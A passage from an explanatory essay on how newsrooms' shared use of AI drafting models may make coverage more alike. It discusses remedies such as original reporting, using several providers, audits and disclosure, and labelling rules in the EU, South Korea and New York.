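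Another reply is that people will continue to do the original reporting. Simon found that AI mostly helped news workers rather than replacing them, and he notes that news organizations still need to gather information. A model can't visit the maternity ward or persuade a frightened employee to talk. But original reporting protects diversity only if newsrooms use the time AI saves to do it. Simon warns that new demands may fill that time immediately, and the Korean journalists who adopted a model cited fewer first-hand sources afterwards.

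Readers can also protect themselves by using several sources. Someone who follows a newspaper, a public broadcaster and a specialist newsletter may still see many perspectives, even if two of the three draft with the same model. But this protection weakens as the sources become more alike, because a second account may then add nothing to the first.

### What newsrooms can do

The best-supported remedy is for journalists to do their reporting before they draft with a model. Wright and colleagues found that models produced a much wider range of claims when given varied source material. The Danish simulation also supports this remedy, because coverage became more alike when rewrites of a rival's stories replaced distinctive ones. Original reporting is also the most expensive remedy, because it takes journalists' time on every story.

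A simpler safeguard would be for reporters to write down their angle and the people they plan to call before they ask a model anything. The model could then help with the draft after the reporter has chosen the story's direction. Nobody appears to have tested this in a newsroom. A fairly easy test would be to assign stories at random to reporters who plan first and reporters who start with the model, then compare their sources.

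Publishers can also download an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters are publicly available, and run it themselves. They can keep using the same version even if its developer changes or withdraws it, and they can train it on their own archives. Pastorino and Moosavi's experiment with BBC summaries suggests that such training can pass on some of an outlet's framing habits to the model.

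Training a model in-house requires equipment, technical staff and a large archive, so it suits national publishers and chains better than a weekly paper with three reporters. Small papers could split the cost, but they would then all draft with the same model. Downloading an open-weight model protects a paper if the supplier suddenly withdraws it, but twenty papers that use the same one unchanged may still write alike.

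Using several providers is cheaper than training a model. If a newspaper chain that drafts everything with one company's model starts assigning each story at random to one of three companies' models, the chance that two of its drafts come from the same company falls from 100% to 33%. In Raghavan's word-game experiments, changing models altered the answers much more than rewording the request did.

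The benefit for actual news may be smaller. Different companies' models produce many of the same ideas and errors, and using three models together did not change the overall pattern in the Danish simulation. Reliability is the stronger argument for a second provider. A newspaper that had already tested another company's model could have switched to it on the evening of 12 June 2026. Adding a provider requires a second contract and repeated testing, since instructions that work well with one model may not work with another.

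Hedden and Raghavan's point about combined systems suggests a different use for several models. An editor could have three of them check the same draft for errors, or suggest people to interview, and then pool the answers. This should catch more mistakes than one model would, provided the models don't all miss the same ones. It would do less to make a newspaper distinctive, because a rival that pooled answers from the same three models would get a similar list of people to interview.

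Regular audits could show whether these measures work. Hodel and West propose monitoring how similar AI models are to each other, as an early warning of collapse. Researchers could do the same for newspapers by comparing rival papers' stories about the same events every few months. They already have suitable methods and would mainly need access to archives and people to code sources and frames. A publisher could run a smaller audit by comparing a sample of its stories with those of its main rivals the next day. But audits only detect the problem, and no study appears to have tested whether editors change anything after seeing the results.

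Disclosure costs even less but has the least direct effect. A note that AI helped write a story does not make the story less like a rival's or show whether both papers used the same model. The note would be more useful if it named the provider and described what the model did. Readers could then judge whether two stories were likely to be independent, and researchers could test whether newspapers that share a provider write more alike. Few newspapers now disclose AI use at all.

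### What the law requires

The main European rule is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, whose labelling duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* explains that publishers must label AI-generated or AI-manipulated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless it has undergone human review or editorial control. For this exemption to apply, a person or company must also hold editorial responsibility for the publication.

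Most established newspapers already have editors and take legal responsibility for what they print. A voluntary code of practice makes the exemption easier for them to use. According to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, media companies that sign the code can rely on their existing editorial procedures and professional standards. The code uses the definition of a media company in the European Media Freedom Act, which protects editorial independence.

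The exemption still requires real editing. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026) warned, in comments on a draft of the European Commission's guidelines, that a mere check of the text would not be enough and that publishers would need substantive oversight and clear accountability. The final guidelines, published on 20 July 2026, are not binding, but Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* notes that they should influence how national authorities enforce the law. Publishers that break the labelling rules risk fines of up to 3% of turnover, according to the trade publication PPC Land (2026).

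Article 50 therefore gives publishers a reason to edit AI drafts properly, which may remove some of a model's errors and stock phrases. But publishers that do so need not tell readers that a model wrote the draft. Even when the law requires a label, they only have to disclose that the text is artificial, not whose model produced it.

The European Media Freedom Act deals with concentration more directly, by requiring EU countries to have rules for assessing how media mergers could affect pluralism and editorial independence. But even if two hundred newspapers subscribe to the same drafting tool, they do not face such an assessment, because they remain separate companies.

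South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026 and requires labels on the output of generative AI. Reuters Institute's *South Korea* explains that people must be able to distinguish journalists' work from AI-generated content. The labelling requirements and who is accountable for AI-assisted news remain unclear, which matters because many stories combine a journalist's work with a model's.

In August 2025, South Korea's government launched a project to develop a national foundation model that would run on domestic data and infrastructure. Such a model could protect Korean newsrooms from decisions made by the US government or American AI companies, and might produce more accurate text about Korean life. But if most newsrooms adopted it, they would depend on a single supplier with close ties to their own government.

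Bills in American states have also focused on labels and human review. The NY FAIR News Act, which New York legislators introduced in early 2026, would require news organizations to label content that generative AI substantially created and have a person review it before publication. As introduced, the bill would not limit how many newsrooms rely on the same provider.

None of these measures limits the concentration of drafting tools or requires newspapers to reveal which ones they use. Competition authorities could act against an AI company that abused its market power, but they would look for harm to customers or rivals, and similarity between news stories would not be enough.

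Critics of monoculture have proposed stronger rules for other fields. Hedden and Raghavan quote a proposal to ban any company's algorithm from dominating an entire sector of hiring or lending. A similar limit on newspapers would give the state a say in how journalists write, which could threaten their independence more than a shared model does.

Hodel and West suggest subsidies for specialized models that serve minority communities or are trained on less common text. They compare this with American tax exemptions for credit unions, which help keep different kinds of banks in business. A subsidy would leave newspapers free to choose their tools, but it would cost public money and might support models that few newsrooms wanted.

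A more modest law could require AI companies and newsroom software firms to report how many news publishers use each model. Anyone calculating how often two stories were drafted with the same model could then use real market shares instead of invented ones, though the law would not make coverage more diverse.
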